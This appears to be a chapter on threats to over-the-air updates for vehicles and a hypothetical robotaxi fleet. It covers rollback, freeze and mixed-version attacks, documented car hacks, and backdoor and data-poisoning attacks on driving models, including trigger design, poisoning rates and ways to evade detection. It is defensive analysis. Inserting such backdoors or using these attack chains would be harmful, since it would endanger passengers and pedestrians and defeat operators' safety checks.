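An attacker with access to the update repository can delay updates for the whole fleet. Software in the cars checks the updates' signatures, and a mistake in that check could also let the attacker change what every car of the same model runs.

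### The server that assigns updates

The assignment server determines which package each car gets. An attacker who controls it can choose among the genuine signed packages but can't sign new ones.

That is enough to create an untested combination. Suppose the fleet has two camera mounts that differ by one degree, and the attacker sends each car the calibration for the other mount. Engineers have tested and signed both calibrations, but at 50 metres a one-degree error shifts a pedestrian's estimated position by about 87 centimetres, well outside the 50-centimetre tolerance in the earlier detector example. The car can prevent this if the signed package lists the hardware it is for and the car checks that list against its own parts.

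The attacker could also skip the canary group and send a package to the whole fleet at once, or target a single car. The server's database makes it easier to target one car because it shows which software each car has. One extra serious crash would hardly stand out among the fleet's usual 73 a year, so the operator's comparison of crash rates would be almost useless for detecting such an attack.

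### Malware through a legitimate updater

In June 2026, researchers at the security company Kaspersky found malware that had reached DoFun head units through their normal update system (*The invisible passenger in your car*). A head unit is the dashboard computer for navigation and music, and it sometimes controls a few of the car's other functions. DoFun's units run Android, and an app called TWCore updates their software.

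TWCore waits for a server to send it a list of apps to download and install. The list can include apps that the unit has never had. Android requires a new version of an app to carry the same developer's signature as the old version, but a new app has no old version to match. Kaspersky found the malware in the folder that TWCore uses for its downloads, and TWCore had installed it in every case Kaspersky observed.

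The malware then downloaded further components in stages. Its purpose was to make money from fake advertising clicks and to build a proxy network, which routes other people's internet traffic through infected devices so that the traffic appears to come from the devices' owners. Kaspersky attributes the campaign with high confidence to the MoYu Group, which has links to BADBOX, a large network of infected Android devices.

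The malicious files were on the same domain as the server that sends TWCore its instructions. Their URLs contain dates from November 2024 to June 2026. If those are upload dates, the campaign went unnoticed for about 19 months, probably because a head unit that secretly carries internet traffic still plays music and shows maps.

Kaspersky doesn't say how many units were infected or how the attackers got into the update channel. They may have broken in or had legitimate access. DoFun told Kaspersky that it had fixed the security problems.

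In this campaign, attackers used a car device's update system against real owners. Kaspersky calls the malware the first documented with an infection chain specific to head units, and reports no attempt to reach the brakes or steering. But one of the malware's commands downloads and runs any code the attackers choose, so they could have used the malware for something else without breaking in again.

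Whether a compromised head unit would endanger anybody depends on how well the car separates it from the controls. In 2015, researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee's steering and brakes through its multimedia system, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, according to Centrum.cz.

### Contractors' systems

A contractor may store diagnostic data, run the phone app or manage the entire update service. An attacker who breaks into the contractor's systems gets whatever access the manufacturer gave the contractor, and often information that helps with further break-ins.

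Kaspersky demonstrated this in an authorised audit of an unnamed manufacturer. IT-Online reports the results, which Kaspersky presented at its 2025 Security Analyst Summit. The researchers worked remotely and started with a contractor's wiki that was open to the internet. A previously unknown flaw let them copy the wiki's list of users and hashed passwords, and some of the passwords were weak enough to guess. They used these to get into the contractor's issue tracker, where engineers had left configuration details for the manufacturer's telematics system, the servers that exchange data with its cars. The details included another file of hashed passwords.

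On the manufacturer's side, a badly configured firewall exposed internal servers. The researchers got into one of them with a password they had already obtained and found a second contractor's credentials there. These credentials gave them full control of the telematics system, including a command for updating the telematics unit, the computer that handles a car's wireless connection. They used the command to upload modified firmware, the software built into a device. From the telematics unit they reached the CAN bus, a network that connects the car's computers, and then systems including the engine and transmission. Kaspersky says an attacker could have changed gear or turned off the engine while somebody was driving.

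The signing key doesn't appear in this account. Most of the failures were ordinary, such as weak passwords, credentials in the wrong place and no two-factor authentication. The last failure was in the car. Kaspersky advised the manufacturer to make sure telematics units verify commands, which suggests this check was missing or too weak. Proper firmware verification could have stopped the attack even after both contractors and the manufacturer's servers had failed.

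Kaspersky says the flaw gave access to all of the manufacturer's connected vehicles but doesn't say how many there were. Kaspersky sells security products, so it has an interest in publicizing such flaws, and outsiders can't check the findings because the manufacturer is anonymous. The account doesn't make clear which effects the researchers produced in a car and which they inferred from their access. Still, each step exploited a common kind of mistake, and the chain is believable.

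An attacker who did the same to a robotaxi wouldn't have to change the AI model. Version 8 would still be on the central computer with the correct hash, and it would detect pedestrians as well as it did in the tests, but the telematics unit could be sending separate commands to the engine. A safety case that covers only the driving software would miss this, so the validated configuration also has to include the telematics unit's firmware.

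In December 2024, researchers revealed that location data for about 800,000 Volkswagen Group vehicles had been accessible online. According to New Atlas, the exposure came from unsecured cloud credentials used by an outside supplier. There is no sign that anyone could have used these credentials to change a car's software, but a supplier able to send updates to that many vehicles would be a much more serious target.

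An attack can also affect vehicles from more than one brand. A single flaw in a supplier's component can affect several manufacturers, according to a Help Net Security article, and some manufacturers share the same cloud platform for updates.

### Staff with legitimate access

Without breaking into the server, an employee who can release updates can approve a bad file, upload a different file from the one approved, or send a package to the wrong cars. A criminal who steals or buys the employee's login can do the same.

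The usual protection is to require a second person to check each release. Waymo's Safety Board already does this for the approval, but it reads reports and doesn't see the file that goes to the cars. An engineer who can upload the final file alone can therefore bypass the whole review. To prevent this, the second person has to confirm that the hash of the uploaded file matches the hash in the approval.

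One person can endanger as many vehicles as they can update without anyone else's approval. The operator can reduce that number fairly easily, for example by letting one engineer update ten test cars alone but requiring two people to approve any larger update. Two employees could still collude, and small companies may not have enough qualified people for a second approval.

### The manufacturer as a threat

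A signature check can't protect a vehicle's owner from the company that holds the signing key. In 2025 the Norwegian public transport operator Ruter had two electric buses tested to find out how much control their makers kept over them. One was a 2022 model from the Dutch company VDL and the other a 2025 model from the Chinese company Yutong.

In *Lion Cage*, Indstøy and Tjomsland report that the VDL bus kept its critical functions effectively isolated, so nobody could stop it remotely. The Yutong bus gave its maker direct digital access to critical systems for updates and diagnostics. *Lion Cage* concludes that Yutong could remotely change, disable or destroy software on the bus, which it calls the "kill switch" scenario. According to Digital Trends, the battery and power management system was accessible over a mobile network.

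The testers found that Yutong could stop a bus this way, but they didn't report that it had ever done so. They also noted in the bus's favour that its design was still simple and its systems were not closely integrated, and they found that its outside cameras were not connected to the internet.

Yutong responded publicly that it complies with the laws and industry standards that apply where its buses operate. That may well be true, but compliance does not rule out the ability to disable a bus.

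The test compared only one bus from each company, and the buses were three years apart in age, so it can't show that Yutong buses in general are less secure than VDL buses, or that Chinese buses are less secure than European ones. Norway had 660 Chinese electric buses in June 2025 and was expecting another 1,200, but the test doesn't show how many of them have the same weakness.

Britain and Denmark opened their own investigations after the test. Digital Trends reports that the British Department for Transport is working with the National Cyber Security Centre, but reports no findings from either country.

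Some people may object to treating a manufacturer as an attacker, because Yutong would lose customers around the world if it disabled a city's buses. The same objection applies to any carmaker with a reputation to protect. Manufacturers also need remote access to fix faults quickly. Any company that can update a vehicle's critical systems could probably disable it, and experts cited by Digital Trends also say the problem isn't limited to one company or country.

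These are good reasons to think that deliberate sabotage by a manufacturer is unlikely in normal times. They are weaker in a war or a serious political dispute, when a government might order a company to act against its own interests. They also don't apply to an attacker who takes over the manufacturer's update servers and so gets the same access to the buses. A transport authority therefore has reason to care about this access even if it trusts the manufacturer completely.

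The same question arises for the hypothetical robotaxi fleet if another company builds the cars and keeps its own access to the battery and brake controllers. The carmaker could then change the validated configuration without using the operator's servers, and the operator might learn of the change only afterwards. Even a legitimate update could invalidate the operator's stopping-distance tests if it makes the brakes respond slightly later.

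VDL's solution of isolating the critical functions would be difficult to copy in a robotaxi. Indstøy and Tjomsland expect cameras and controls to become so integrated in automated buses that isolation will be impossible. That may be too strong, because engineers can still isolate some parts, such as a simple emergency brake. But a car steered by an AI model needs a connection from the model to the steering, and over-the-air updates need a connection from the operator's servers to the model. Whoever controls the update can then influence the steering, even without direct access to the steering controller.

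The operator could instead require its own approval for every update, including those from the carmaker. The car would install new braking software only if both companies had signed it. Neither company could then change the car's software alone, and an attacker would have to compromise both. But either company could also delay an urgent repair.

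## Attacks on delivery and installation in the vehicle

Even if the operator's servers and signing key are safe, version 8 still has to cross a phone network, reach the right computer in each robotaxi and install properly. An attacker who controls the connection but has no signing key can't make a car accept a malicious file, as long as the car checks signatures correctly. But they can influence which genuine files the car gets, and when.

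Uptane ranks attackers' goals from least to most severe: reading updates, blocking them, making a computer fail, and controlling the vehicle. The table lists attacks that don't need a signing key.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the car runs afterwards | Safety claim affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | Copies the update in transit | The approved version | Product details stay confidential |
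| Blocking | Stops the traffic, or slows it to a trickle | The old version | The operator fixes faults in time |
| Freeze | Keeps offering an old signed release as if it were the latest | The old version | The operator fixes faults in time |
| Rollback | Gets the car to install an older signed release | A version the operator has replaced | The car runs the current validated configuration |
| Mixed versions | Combines signed parts that don't work together | A combination nobody tested | The car runs the current validated configuration |

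### Reading or altering an update

An attacker who only reads version 8 changes nothing in the car, so the test results still apply. But they can compare it with version 7, work out which security flaw the operator fixed, and exploit that flaw in cars that don't have version 8 yet. A cautious rollout gives them more time to do this. Waymo took seven weeks to install its 2024 fix for gates and chains across the fleet. If a security fix took that long, the last cars would remain vulnerable for weeks after an attacker could first study it.

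Altering the file achieves less, because the car rejects the download and keeps version 7, so the attacker has in effect blocked the update. The attacker could also send a computer so much data that it runs out of storage and perhaps stops working.

A failed installation can disable a vehicle even without an attacker. Volkswagen warns owners that after an unsuccessful over-the-air update, which it calls rare, the car may not start or shift into any gear, including neutral. A robotaxi in that state would have to be towed. A/B partitions make such a failure less likely.

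Mahmood (2021), in *Systematic Threat Assessment and Security Testing of Automotive Over-The-Air Updates*, ran attacks on Uptane's reference implementation, the sample code that shows how the framework works. Mahmood drew attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into smaller steps, and wrote software to turn them into tests. The code resisted many of the attacks, but it was vulnerable to eavesdropping and to denial of service, which overloads a system until it stops responding to legitimate requests. This is roughly what one would expect, since signing a file doesn't encrypt it or keep a connection open. A carmaker's own version could be more or less secure than the sample code.

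### Blocking updates and freezing a car on an old version

The simplest way to block an update is to cut the connection, but then the operator can see that the car is offline. A slow-retrieval attack is harder to notice. The attacker lets through just enough data to avoid a timeout, so both the car and the server still register the download as in progress.

In a freeze attack, an attacker responds to the car's update request with an old release that has a valid signature, so the car treats its software as up to date. To prevent this, the car needs a way to check how recent the response is, such as signed metadata with an expiry date.

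Robotaxis often park together, so an attacker near a depot might be able to block updates to many of them at once. Suppose 500 of the fleet's cars use one depot and together drive 100,000 miles a day, and a newly discovered fault has raised their serious-crash rate from one per ten million miles to one per million. Blocking the fix would then cause about one extra serious crash every 11 days, without the attacker changing anything in the cars.

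It can be difficult to tell whether an attacker is keeping a car on old software or the car is out of date for an innocent reason. Volkswagen is releasing ID. Software 3.9.1, an update for its older electric cars, in stages and only to cars that already have version 3.7 or later, according to ecomento's *VW bringt Batterie-Vorkonditionierung per Update in ältere ID.-Modelle* (2026). The owner must also have agreed to over-the-air updates, and the battery must be at least half charged. A car that misses 3.9.1 can't get later over-the-air updates either. Volkswagen therefore can't treat every old version as a sign of an attack.

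A robotaxi operator has an easier job because it owns the cars and can charge them, park them and approve updates itself. It could set a deadline for installing each release and withdraw any car that misses it. This would limit the harm from blocked updates even if the operator never found out why a car had missed the deadline.

### Rollback to a version with known faults

In a rollback attack, a car has version 8 of its software and the attacker gets it to reinstall version 7. The operator tested, approved and signed version 7, so the car is running a configuration that was once validated, but the operator may have replaced it because of something it learned later. In 2025, Waymo recalled software releases because its cars could run into gates and chains. Waymo had presumably approved and signed those releases, so an attacker who could get a car to accept one would bring back the fault without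 writing any code.

A car can't refuse every old version, because the operator may need to go back to version 7 if version 8 turns out to be worse. The car has to tell whether the operator or an attacker ordered the rollback, and it can't do this by checking the signature on version 7, which is the same in both cases.

### A new detector with an old planner

Suppose the release contains two files, a new detection model and a new planner. The new model gives partly hidden people lower scores than the old one did. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van gets a score of 0.5 when the car is 50 metres away, and doesn't reach 0.8 until the car is 20 metres away. The engineers knew this, so they set the new planner to brake at 0.5. The old planner brakes at 0.8, which suited the old model.

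The car is travelling at 15 metres a second, or about 34 mph. It takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres a second every second, so it needs about 26 metres to stop. With the new planner, it stops 24 metres short of the pedestrian. With the old planner, it starts to react only 20 metres away and hits the pedestrian at about 19 mph.

An attacker can create this combination by letting the new model through and blocking the planner update, which leaves the car with the latest model and its previous planner. All the checks described so far would pass, because both files have valid signatures and match their hashes. A rollback check would also pass, because the car hasn't replaced either file with an older version.

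The claims about the individual parts are also still true. The detector finds pedestrians as reliably as it did in the tests, and the old planner responds to scores as it always did. But the claim that the car as a whole brakes for pedestrians is no longer supported, because the evidence for it came from tests of the new model with the new planner.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with each release. If an update has five parts (weights, calibration, map, planner and settings) and each exists in two signed versions, there are 32 ways to combine them, and the engineers have tested two. After a third release there are 243, of which they have tested three. Many of the others would probably work, but nobody has evidence about which ones.

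Carmakers already deal with this kind of dependency. Škoda's battery pre-heating feature requires changes to the infotainment system and to the vehicle and battery control computers. Jiří Vlček, who manages Škoda's online updates, said this places "enormous demands" on implementation and testing, according to InsideEVs' *VW And Skoda EV Owners Have Waited Years For Battery Preconditioning*. If only two of the three computers got the update, the battery would probably stay cold, which is a much smaller problem than a planner that brakes too late.

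There also needs to be a check that the set is complete, so that the vehicle can follow Bhattacharjee and Shi's advice to install either everything in a release or nothing. That check has to run somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because Uptane's threat model includes attackers who may also intercept messages inside the vehicle. In many designs, one computer downloads the update and passes the pieces to the others, so whoever controls that computer can choose which pieces to withhold.

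### From the radio to the driving computer

An attacker can also bypass the update system and break into the car through a computer with an external connection, usually the telematics or infotainment unit. Neither unit normally steers the car, so several barriers have to fail before the attacker can affect the driving.

The attacker first needs a flaw in software that accepts data from outside, such as a web browser or the code that handles Bluetooth. Exploiting it often gives only limited rights on the infotainment unit, and a second flaw may be needed for full control. The attacker must then get past the gateway, a computer that connects the car's internal networks and decides which messages may pass between them. The gateway should allow the infotainment unit's requests for the outside temperature but block any command from it to apply the brakes.

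An attacker who gets past the gateway can target the vehicle's controls or the driving computer. On a traditional CAN bus, the receiving computer has no built-in way to check who sent a message, so a forged braking command may look like a real one. Changing the AI model is harder because the attacker also has to get past the driving computer's signature check and secure boot.

A gateway only helps if its rules are correct. *0 Days And Mitigations Roadways To Exploit And Secure Connected BMW Cars* describes logic flaws in the central gateway of BMW cars that let researchers remotely send unauthorised diagnostic requests to the CAN buses. Mechanics use diagnostic requests to test parts and load software, so a car cannot reject them all. Some of the BMW modules also accepted them above a certain speed, when no mechanic would be working on the car.

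### The Jeep Cherokee in 2015

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) showed that an attacker could send forged CAN messages in an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee without being in or very near the car. Researchers had known for years that such messages could affect a car's brakes or steering, but the usual objection was that an attacker had to be that close to send them.

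Hackers used a Jeep's touch-screen infotainment system to cut the transmission and later disable the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. Fortune (2015) reported that the Wired reporter driving the Jeep wrote that the commands could also reach the steering, and that the laptop sending them could be on the other side of the country.

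Fiat Chrysler had new software ready, but owners had to download and install it themselves or ask a dealer to do it, according to Autoblog (2015). An over-the-air update could have reached the 1.4 million recalled vehicles much sooner.

### Tencent Keen Security Lab and Tesla

In September 2016, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, took remote control of an unmodified Tesla Model S, both parked and moving. *Free-Fall*, by Nie, Liu and Du, describes how the team entered over a wireless connection and then compromised the instrument cluster, central display and gateway. IBTimes UK's *Tesla hackers take remote control of door locks, lights and brakes* reports that the researchers could operate the sunroof, lights and brakes. The car first had to connect to a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot.

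Tesla released an over-the-air fix within ten days of receiving the report, according to Wccftech's *Hackers Successfully Hijack Tesla Model S to Remotely Control the Vehicle*. The company disputed that the attack was fully remote or as easy as the researchers had suggested. In the same month, it introduced code signing for new system firmware.

Ten months later the team announced in Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) that it had found new flaws in several modules, bypassed the code signing, and could again control computers on the CAN bus of a car with the latest firmware. *Over-the-Air*, by Nie, Liu and colleagues, reports that this time the researchers also compromised the Autopilot computer, which runs Tesla's driver-assistance software. Their presentation slides show that they reached it from the central display.

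The Autopilot result is the most worrying of these findings for a safety case, because somebody with full control of the driving computer might be able to replace a model after the car has checked its signature. The research is old and Tesla has changed its cars substantially since then, so it is weak evidence of how secure they are today. But it shows that an operator can't rely on a car's code signing until somebody has tested whether an attacker can get around it.

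### The Volkswagen ID.4 in 2026

In November 2026, researchers from the Budapest company PCA Cyber Security showed journalists from The Times that they could break into a Volkswagen ID.4 using Bluetooth. They tracked the car, recorded a conversation through the emergency-call microphone, and read messages and contacts from a connected phone. They also operated the heating, wipers and sunroof, according to Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen*.

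The researchers got in through PerfektBlue, a set of four flaws in BlueSDK, Bluetooth software from the supplier OpenSynergy that several carmakers use. The Hacker News' *PerfektBlue Bluetooth Vulnerabilities Expose Millions of Vehicles to Remote Code Execution* (2025) reports that PCA calls PerfektBlue only an entry point, because how far an attacker can go depends on the car's design and perhaps on further flaws. Autotypos' *«Χάκαραν» αυτοκίνητο και απέκτησαν πρόσβαση στο μικρόφωνο και τις λειτουργίες του* (2026) reports further flaws in the ID.4, where an administrator account had no password and the researchers got past the protection that isolates the infotainment system from other parts of the car.

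The attack isn't easy to carry out. According to heise online's *PerfektBlue*, someone in the car has to accept a Bluetooth pairing request, and Volkswagen assumes the attacker must be within five to seven metres, though an attacker could extend that range. Autotypos reports that the demonstration required physical access to the inside of the car, and that another method depended on something the user did while connecting a device.

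Volkswagen said that the safety of its customers and vehicles was never at risk, and that attackers can't reach the steering, brakes or accelerator. According to Rinnovabili's *Attacco hacker Volkswagen*, the researchers didn't control any of the three, which is consistent with the second claim but doesn't prove it. The first claim seems a little too strong, because a driver might well be startled if the wipers stopped in heavy rain. In a robotaxi with a camera behind the windscreen, losing the wipers could also expose the detector to conditions in which engineers haven't tested it.

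Earlier work on Volkswagen's electric cars found a similar boundary. In *Back-connect to the connected car*, Serdyuk and Kondikov (2022) got full control of the ID.3's infotainment unit, partly because a script for updating it from a USB stick didn't check for a signature. They also got into the central computer that contains the gateway, but only after gaining physical access to the hardware. They demonstrated listening to passengers, connecting to the cameras and controlling the charging, but not control of the steering or braking.

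An attack that starts over Bluetooth can reach beyond the infotainment system. In 2025, PCA reported getting from Bluetooth to the CAN bus of a Nissan Leaf, after bypassing secure boot and compromising a separate communications processor. It said this gave access to the steering.

| Vehicle and year of report | Way in | Driving functions controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Infotainment, over a wireless connection | Brakes and transmission, with steering also reported |
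| Tesla Model S, 2016 | Malicious Wi-Fi hotspot | Brakes |
| Volkswagen ID.3, 2022 | USB, and physical access for the central computer | None demonstrated |
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | Bluetooth | Steering, according to the researchers |
| Volkswagen ID.4, 2026 | Bluetooth, with a pairing request | None demonstrated |

### Why the ID.4 fix took so long

Cybernews reports that Volkswagen took 18 months to fix the problem, but the length of the delay depends on the starting date. According to Infobae's *Investigadores espiaron conversaciones y siguieron por GPS a un Volkswagen ID.4* (2026), PCA says it told Volkswagen on 19 June 2024, the day it confirmed the flaws in an ID.4. That was 29 months before the demonstration. OpenSynergy released patches in September 2024, but some manufacturers didn't receive them until June 2025. PCA published its findings in July 2025, 16 months before the demonstration.

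Volkswagen says it quickly fixed cars running software later than version 5.0. Older versions took longer because the company had to change its planned update schedule and repeat its approval process, according to Infobae and Clubic's *Écoute de l'habitacle et suivi GPS* (2026). Some delay seems reasonable, because a security fix needs testing like any other update, but it seems unlikely that the tests needed more than two years.

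Even then, cars with version 4 have to go to a workshop for the fix, while cars with version 3 get it over the air, according to Clubic. Cybernews contrasts this with a case from the same month in which researchers found they could track, unlock and start cars from two unnamed manufacturers. Both companies fixed the problem in about two hours. Those flaws may have been on the companies' servers, where one change protects every car at once. Volkswagen has to get new software into each affected car, and press reports put the number in the hundreds of thousands.

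## Tampering with the AI model before or after it is signed

An attacker can also corrupt the AI model, and the timing determines which checks can catch it. If they corrupt version 8 before the operator signs it, every robotaxi will run a dangerous file that has a valid signature and is exactly the one the engineers tested. If they alter the model after signing, the file in the car will no longer match its signature, so a check can catch the change if it runs at the right moment.

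Tampering with the model before the tests, like altering the source code, leaves the claim of equivalence true, but it invalidates the claim that a model which does well in the tests will also do well on the road.

### Why inspection seldom reveals a changed model

An engineer reviewing code can ask what each new line is for, although attackers can disguise malicious code. A model's weights can't be reviewed this way, because training adjusts them all together and no single weight stands for "pedestrian" or "brake". If the operator retrains version 7 on another month of driving data, nearly every weight in version 8 will be slightly different, whether or not somebody poisoned part of that data. The hashes of the two files will differ in either case, so comparing them can't reveal the poisoning.

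Tests of average accuracy may not help either, because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. Suppose a detector finds 93% of the pedestrians in 100,000 test images with one pedestrian each. A backdoored copy works just as well, except that it misses anyone carrying a green umbrella. If ten of the images contain a green umbrella, the backdoor lowers the score to 92.99% at worst. Training the same network twice from different random starting points usually produces a bigger difference.

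Settings are easier to inspect than weights. A detection threshold is a single number and a camera's calibration is a short list, so an engineer can compare them with the values from the tests. But a team that thinks of the model as just its weights might forget to check the settings.

### Poisoned data, borrowed models and altered training

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. Hoffnung and Hefetz, cloud security architects at the vehicle-security company CYMOTIVE, demonstrated this with training images sorted into one folder for pedestrians and one for vehicles. When they swapped the labels, as an attacker might, the model identified pedestrians as vehicles and vehicles as pedestrians, with an accuracy of over 70%. They sent the model through a commercial cloud service to a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer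 that stood in for a car's ECU.

An update system delivers a poisoned model as reliably as a good one. But this particular model poses little threat to an operator that tests its releases, because a detector that mistakes most pedestrians for vehicles would fail any reasonable test. Hoffnung and Hefetz also say the attack would not be possible if the operator properly secured, monitored and logged its cloud systems. That may be true of an attack by an intruder, but some people label images as part of their ordinary work, and a few thousand bad labels from one of them might not look unusual in a log.

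Many of those people work for other companies. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, point out that two well-known driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, credit an outside company, Scale AI, with labelling. Another, BDD100K, used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The paper's hypothetical attacker works for such a supplier and can change the data, but knows nothing about how the developers will train on it.

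A developer can also import a backdoor along with somebody else's model. Many teams start from a published network and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. To test whether this removes a backdoor, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, retrained a backdoored lane detector on clean data for 50 passes. The attack still succeeded 63.7% of the time, down from 74.2%. This result is for one model and one attack, but it's a good reason not to rely on fine-tuning to remove backdoors.

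Finally, an attacker with access to the training computers could change the training code so that it mixes in poisoned examples while it runs. An audit of the stored data would not reveal this. The operator therefore has to review its training code as carefully as the code that goes into the cars, and provenance records should show which data, code and starting model produced each release.

### A delivery rider who vanishes from the prediction

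In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a world model, a network that predicts how the road will look next from the last few frames of video. A second network uses this prediction to choose the car's path. The researchers used two published research models, VaViM for the prediction and VaVAM for the path, with front-camera footage from nuScenes.

Each training clip had eight frames. In the poisoned clips, the researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, so the world model learned that such riders disappear. The researchers trained the path network only on clean driving data, but it planned using the world model's prediction of a clear road, so it tended to keep going.

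The table shows the results when the rider was visible in all four of the frames that the model received.

| Share of poisoned clips | Rider missing from the prediction | Car keeps going when it should slow or stop | Both | Path error without the trigger (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 37.2 |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% | 33.7 |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 33.8 |

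The last column is the most worrying for a safety case because both poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one on ordinary scenes. A developer who chose the model with the best score on this measure would have chosen a poisoned one.

The researchers digitally edited recorded footage and looked at the path the network proposed, but no car followed that path, even in a simulator. The clean model also lost the rider nearly a fifth of the time, so it was far from ready for the road. It's unclear how many cases the percentages are based on, because an appendix lists 28 validation clips with the trigger for the 5% model, and 92.5% of 28 isn't a whole number. Still, the gap between 12.5% and 86.2% is too large to dismiss as noise, even with a few dozen clips.

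### Mud, cones and other cars as triggers

Liao and colleagues built a backdoor for lane detection, which a car uses to stay between the painted lines. The backdoor could make the detected lanes disappear, shift sideways by 60 pixels or rotate by nine degrees. The trigger was a small patch of mud or a traffic cone on the road. They poisoned 10% of the training data, using an image generator to paint the trigger into a square covering less than 0.2% of each poisoned picture.

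The mud trigger was tested digitally on four lane detectors. On CULane, which shows mostly busy city scenes, the attack succeeded between 66.5% and 76.4% of the time, averaged over the different effects, and accuracy on clean images fell by between 0.8 and 3.1 percentage points. On TuSimple, which shows highways, the success rate was between 80.7% and 95.4%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. A careful engineer might investigate a drop of three points, but the most successful attack, on a detector called RESA, reduced accuracy by only 0.14 points, from 96.81% to 96.67%.

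These researchers also tried the attack with real objects. They placed cones on four closed roads, took 100 pictures by day and night, and fed them to a poisoned detector, which made the mistake they intended in 57% of the pictures. When they added artificial rain, blur or obstructions, the rate fell to between 45% and 49%. This is better evidence than a digital test, but they tested the detector only on photographs, not in a self-driving car.

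*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a quite different trigger, graffiti combined with text in another language, to attack DriveVLM, a driving model that processes both images and language. It reports average success rates of 86.67% on the smaller version and 90% on the larger, with poisoning rates as low as 2.5%. The false positive rates were 0.19% and zero respectively, so the backdoor hardly ever activated by accident.

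*MOBA* (2025) describes a backdoor attack on lidar models. Attackers put a material with particular reflective properties on their own vehicle, and cars with the poisoned model then fail to detect that vehicle accurately. The researchers evaluated the attack on data they had collected outdoors. Operators therefore can't assume that lidar is immune to this kind of attack, which also works on cameras. If the same attacker has poisoned both the camera and lidar models, one object might carry the triggers for both.

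The trigger can also be the movements of other cars rather than an object. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two cars overtake the victim at the same time, one on each side, and the victim suddenly turns left. They poisoned recordings of drives by changing both the victim's action after the manoeuvre and the reward, which is the score used in training to rate an action. They report that the attack was effective against five driving agents in MetaDrive, a simulator in which the agents received processed information about nearby objects instead of raw camera images. Because the attackers drive away, they would leave nothing suspicious at the roadside.

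### The chance of testing a trigger by accident

Suppose a trigger appears in one driving scene in a million, and the engineers test version 8 on 100,000 scenes chosen at random. The probability that at least one of them contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%,

or about 10%. For a 95% chance, the engineers would need about three million scenes.

They would also have to recognise the backdoor's effect among the detector's ordinary errors. If each scene has one pedestrian and the detector misses 7% of them, the test produces about 7,000 misses, and the one caused by the backdoor looks much like the others. An engineer would need several examples to work out that the green umbrella was the cause, rather than the rain or the poor light.

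Real driving provides more scenes than any test. If a robotaxi meets ten new scenes in every mile, the invented fleet meets 20 million a day, and a one-in-a-million trigger would appear about 20 times a day. A canary group of 100 cars would meet it about once every five days. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would choose something rarer, ideally something that never appears on a road unless the attacker puts it there. Random testing can't find a trigger like that, however many scenes the engineers run.

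A backdoor also undermines the earlier calculation of how many compromised miles are acceptable. All 10,000 cars could run a backdoored model for a year and crash at the normal rate. The number of extra crashes would depend on how often somebody showed the cars the trigger, which can't be estimated from the fleet's mileage.

### Searching for a backdoor on purpose

Engineers are more likely to detect a poisoned model if they deliberately test it with unusual objects. Shuai and colleagues showed their poisoned model two objects similar to the trigger, a yellow rider. The whole attack succeeded 24.6% of the time with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle, compared with 12.5% when a clean model was shown the yellow rider. A tester who tried many riders and bicycles might therefore have noticed something odd without guessing the exact trigger.

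An attacker can make a backdoor harder to detect by making its trigger more specific. Chen and colleagues found that a model poisoned to react to two overtaking cars also reacted to one. They added training examples in which a single car overtakes and the victim drives on normally, so that only the exact manoeuvre would set off the backdoor. This reduces accidental activations, leaving testers with fewer clues.

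Another approach is to look for the damage inside the network. Liao and colleagues removed neurons, the network's small processing units, from the last convolutional layer of a poisoned lane detector. Removing 50 of the 512 neurons hardly affected the backdoor. Removing 400 cut the attack's success rate to 15.9%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images from 74.2% to 21.2%, which made the detector useless.

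They could measure all this only because they had made the backdoor themselves and knew its trigger. An operator who prunes or retrains a suspect model cannot measure whether the attack still works, and may not know whether the model ever had a backdoor.

The training data may be a better place to look, although automated tools did poorly in this study. When asked to find visual anomalies in 100 poisoned pictures, a general-purpose vision-language model detected 6% of the cones and 3% of the mud patches. Three detectors for AI-generated images caught less than 3% of the mud pictures. A person who compared the pictures with their labels could do better, since some labels place the lane 60 pixels from the painted one. In the *BadDreamer* clips, a rider disappears halfway through. A rider who vanishes far down the road should stand out, though not every reviewer would be suspicious, because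 an oncoming rider also leaves the picture naturally after passing the car.

If 2.5% of the examples are poisoned, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. At 1%, which can be enough for an attack, the chance falls to 63%. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 78.2% with 1% of the training demonstrations poisoned, although the attacked models control robots, not vehicles. For an operator with a million training clips, 1% is 10,000 clips. Editing that many by hand would be a lot of work for one dishonest employee, but somebody with access to the database could do it with a script.

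Even together, these searches can't prove that a model has no backdoor. Each one looks for a particular kind of trace, and an attacker can test methods against the published tools before choosing one.

### Changing the model in the car

After the operator has signed version 8, an attacker who gets into a car's driving computer can replace the weights there. They could also change the detection threshold, camera calibration or preprocessing without touching the weights.

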